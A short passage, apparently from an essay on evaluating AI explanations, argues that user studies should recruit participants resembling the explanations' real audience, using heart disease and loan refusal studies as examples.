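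Finally, the participants should resemble the people the explanation is for. Liedeker and colleagues' participants were members of the public, so their ratings of heart disease explanations are weak evidence of what cardiologists would find useful. Participants in the credit study had to imagine being refused a loan, but someone who has been refused one knows their own debts, job prospects and family commitments. Such people are harder to recruit, so researchers could start with a large study of volunteers to eliminate explanations that help nobody, then test the rest on a smaller group of real applicants.
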